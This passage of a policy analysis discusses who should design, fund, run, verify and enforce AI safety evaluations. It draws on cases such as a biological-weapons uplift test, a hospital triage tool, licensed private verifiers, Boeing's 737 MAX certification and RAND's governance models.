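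The criteria first rule out anyone who couldn't do the job. The choice among the rest then depends on speed and independence. A test designer with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body would notice a bad test. For example, an institute could run a company's cyber test on an older model that the institute knows is good at hacking. If that model scored badly, the test would be suspect.

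This is a practical way to use companies' expertise without trusting them. But the criteria can conflict, and the paper includes no weights to show which matter more. For example, an urgent test that needs classified information might call for both a company's speed and an institute's security clearance.

### Assigning tests by layer

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide the work by what someone wants to learn. In their example of false information, a capability test measures how often a model gets facts wrong. A human interaction test measures whether people believe the errors, which may depend on how the product labels its answers. A study of wider effects might examine whether the public's trust in news has changed.

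One proposal divides the work into three layers, covering capabilities, interactions and wider effects. It gives the main responsibility for capability tests to the model's developer, and for interaction tests to the company that builds the product. Governments, civic groups and other outsiders are often best placed to study the wider effects. Everyone keeps some responsibility for every layer, and work on all three can go on at once.

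It is reasonable to divide the work according to who has the relevant knowledge and control, because a developer can fix a model and a product company can see how customers behave. But Weidinger and colleagues all worked for Google DeepMind, and their scheme leaves the main tests of a model with companies like their employer, though they see good reasons for independent auditors to test capabilities too. They also argue that a legitimate process, such as a democratic institution or a deliberation that includes the people affected, should set the acceptable level of performance.

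### A test for help with biological weapons

These schemes differ on who should run the main tests of the imagined developer's claim about pathogens. Weidinger and colleagues would start with the developer. The rule from the nine industries points to a public body or to testers it appoints, because the harm would fall on outsiders and nobody understands the risk well.

Thurnherr and colleagues divide the work by type of test. Tests that try to extract detailed instructions for advanced weapons may require classified knowledge and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues want safety institutes to design these in-house. Uplift studies can use unclassified tasks, so they would have public bodies pay several outside teams to design them, and perhaps require companies to design some that others can verify.

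That division is sensible, and the same people could run the tests they design. The developer should still test first, since it can stop a dangerous model before outsiders have access to it. Thurnherr and colleagues expect an uplift study to be fairly cheap to design, but running one with enough participants could cost about $2 million.

Developers should pay, through the same kind of levy as for audits. Britain has recently relied on voluntary contributions for related work. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If the laboratory tests AI models, both companies will have a stake in the results.

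### A check of a hospital triage tool

Software could read a nurse's notes on each emergency patient and suggest who should see a doctor first. The main danger is that it would put someone having a heart attack at the back of the queue.

Weidinger and colleagues' layers suit this case better. The model's developer can test whether the model ranks written cases correctly. The toolmaker can test whether busy nurses notice a bad ranking. The health service can compare hospitals to see whether some groups of patients now wait longer.

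Stein and colleagues' rule does not clearly settle whether public or private inspectors should examine medical software, and their advice on AI excludes finished products. The software can do serious harm, which suggests public inspectors, but Stein and colleagues rate the information involved as not very sensitive, which makes private inspectors easier to use. Countries have chosen differently, with American officials examining many devices themselves and Britain allowing private companies to serve as approved bodies. By Thurnherr and colleagues' criteria, the manufacturer could design the test, because hospitals can later compare the software's rankings with what happened to the patients.

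A single hospital would struggle to test the tool well. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the most urgent patients, testers need about 300 such patients with no misses. If 2% of arrivals are that urgent, finding 300 takes about 15,000 arrivals. A department that sees 150 people a day would need 100 days, but ten departments of that size could finish in ten. Pooling the results could conceal one hospital where the tool works badly, so each hospital would still have to monitor its own patients.

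The table shows the division that these arguments seem to support.

| Task | Help with biological weapons | Hospital triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Set the question | A legislature or regulator decides how much added risk is tolerable, and a safety institute turns that into tasks | The medical regulator, with emergency staff and patients |
| Pay | Developers, through a levy | The manufacturer before approval, and the health service for later monitoring |
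| Test | The developer first, then a safety institute for the most sensitive tests and outside teams for the uplift study | The manufacturer, then several hospitals together, without using the results to treat patients |
| Check | A second institute or auditor with the same access | An approved body before sale, and the regulator afterwards |
| Act | A regulator that can restrict the model, such as the EU's AI Office | The hospital, which can switch the tool off, and the regulator, which can act against the product everywhere |

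Britain could follow the right-hand column largely with its existing institutions, but it lacks the levy, the threshold and the regulator listed in the left-hand column.

### Licensed private verifiers

Some American legislators want governments to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws and bills so far. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets a body apply for official designation if it can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months.

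The main objection is that developers would shop around for a lenient verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that disliked one rating agency's verdict on its securities could go to another, and securities full of risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. A licence alone wouldn't have prevented this, since the agencies already had government recognition.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund, paid for by a levy on companies. A separate administrator would choose the verifier and pay it for completing agreed stages of work, whatever it found. Verifiers would supply evidence, and regulators and courts would decide what to do about it. Legislators and standards bodies would write the rules but not carry out evaluations, and another body would inspect the verifiers' work. A verifier could also report that it had too little evidence to judge, so a company couldn't pass by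 withholding documents.

The fund is a good answer to the rating-agency problem, but it requires many new roles and institutions, including a licensing body, an administrator for the fund, certifiers for individual evaluators and an arbitrator for disputes over access. Most of these don't exist. Building them for a handful of frontier developers would be hard to justify, but Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to check everyday products too. Their example is a school tutor built on a frontier model, which would need a verifier that understands education. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from a market for verification, although the case for checking products in use doesn't depend on that.

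Companies are meanwhile making their own arrangements. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as a partner. This could let evaluators see much more than most laws do. But the company decides which evaluators to admit, and Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already arisen over what the evaluators may publish.

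### What happened when Boeing certified its own aircraft

Aviation shows how delegation can fail even with a strong regulator. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency while the manufacturer pays them. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX.

Boeing had added software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, and made it much more powerful during development. Key FAA officials didn't know about the change. The software could act on a false reading from a single sensor, and played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information, that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns, and that FAA managers had at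 times overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

Stein and colleagues class aviation as one of the most heavily public regimes, with about 1,800 officials, most of them technical specialists. Yet these officials didn't fully understand the part that failed. Headcount and legal authority are therefore weak evidence that a public body is really doing the checking.

Defenders of delegation can reply that the FAA had used it for decades while flying became far safer, and that no agency could examine every part of every aircraft itself. Congress seems to have agreed. In December 2020 it kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for this work, and it introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

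Licensed AI verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's in-house reviewers, because they wouldn't be the developer's employees. Embedded evaluators are closer to Boeing's arrangement, especially if the developer pays them and can remove them. Under either system, officials could delegate routine checks but should examine anything new and dangerous themselves. Officials also need to be told about late changes, such as a weakened safeguard.

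### RAND's four models

A regulator can also leave the testing to others and focus on getting companies to comply. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care, and drew up four governance models for AI. They work at RAND, which paid for the study partly with gifts from Open Philanthropy. The models are meant to protect AI systems from theft and misuse, but the same choices arise in testing.

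| Model | Who must comply | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Every developer of high-risk models | It costs companies the most and could slow innovation | Requirements can rise with risk, and can set a result without dictating the method |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Developers that want federal customers | A developer can escape by not selling to the government | Federal business is attractive, and the burden on everyone else is low |
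| Certification by an industry consortium | Developers that choose to join | The consortium may set weak standards to attract members | Members know the technology and may respect rules they helped to write |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Security will vary from company to company | It imposes no burden, and officials can still share intelligence and expertise |

Mitch and colleagues rate the first model highest for security and compliance. They recommend choosing among the models based on how dangerous AI is and how much the market will protect the public. If a stolen or misused AI model could cause a catastrophe, they think strict government standards may be warranted.

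For pathogens, the second and third models have a serious flaw because an epidemic would hurt people whether or not the developer had federal customers or belonged to a consortium. The most careless developer would also be the least likely to join. Industry rules can work, but usually with government power behind them. For example, North American electricity companies follow security standards set by an industry body, which relies on government-authorised powers to enforce them.

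The second model would suit some everyday products better. A public health service that buys triage tools could refuse any that hadn't passed an independent test, without waiting for a new law. In Britain, this policy would cover most of the market, because manufacturers have few other customers for these tools.

### Should AISI build a market or fund research?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to use government purchasing in a similar way. They argue that AISI can no longer count on seeing models before release, so it should develop roles that don't depend on such access. One is to anchor Britain's private assurance market by developing its Inspect software into a standard industry tool and helping set requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service could then certify firms that met those requirements, giving public buyers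 a list of suppliers.

*AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) had already reported on a workshop where experts saw institutes as developers of standards and coordinators of outside testers, as well as testers. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that anchoring a market would take AISI beyond its present job as a security research body, and that ministers would have to widen its mandate.

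An institute that helps an industry to grow may become reluctant to criticise it. The FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it until 1996, when Congress removed the duty to promote it after a fatal crash. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan partly avoids this problem, because a separate body would certify the firms. Firms that all use Inspect could also miss the same fault. AISI could reduce this risk by asking some firms to repeat important tests with different software.

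*Assuring Growth*, by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, cites modelling that puts the global market for assurance technology at $276 billion by 2030. The paper's definition includes products for security, authentication and risk management, so the figure is a poor guide to demand for independent testing. A government would create more reliable demand for such testing by requiring it in its own contracts.

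Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn AISI against becoming a research funder, which they think could overstretch its technical staff. But AISI already funds research, including through the £27 million Alignment Project. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public bodies pay outside teams to run unclassified uplift studies, which would mean more research funding from AISI.

The burden may be smaller than the warning implies. For the Alignment Project, AISI's researchers helped shortlisted teams improve their plans over three or four weeks. If that took one day a week for each of the 101 teams, the total was about 350 days, or roughly a year and a half of one person's time. Reading the first outlines took extra time, but the total was probably still modest for a research team the size of AISI's. The warning applies more to particular specialists, because the few people who can judge a proposal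 on AI deception, for instance, are often the ones AISI needs to test the next model for it.

AISI could keep its influence over research without running the grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar arrangement for research on how to verify what AI systems do, in which AISI would help choose priorities and lend its experts to ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research. ARIA or another research agency could also handle applications, contracts and payments for uplift studies, while AISI wrote the questions and reviewed the finalists. This would take little of AISI's specialists' time and make a grants programme less likely to stall when a few people leave, as may have happened to the Alignment Project.
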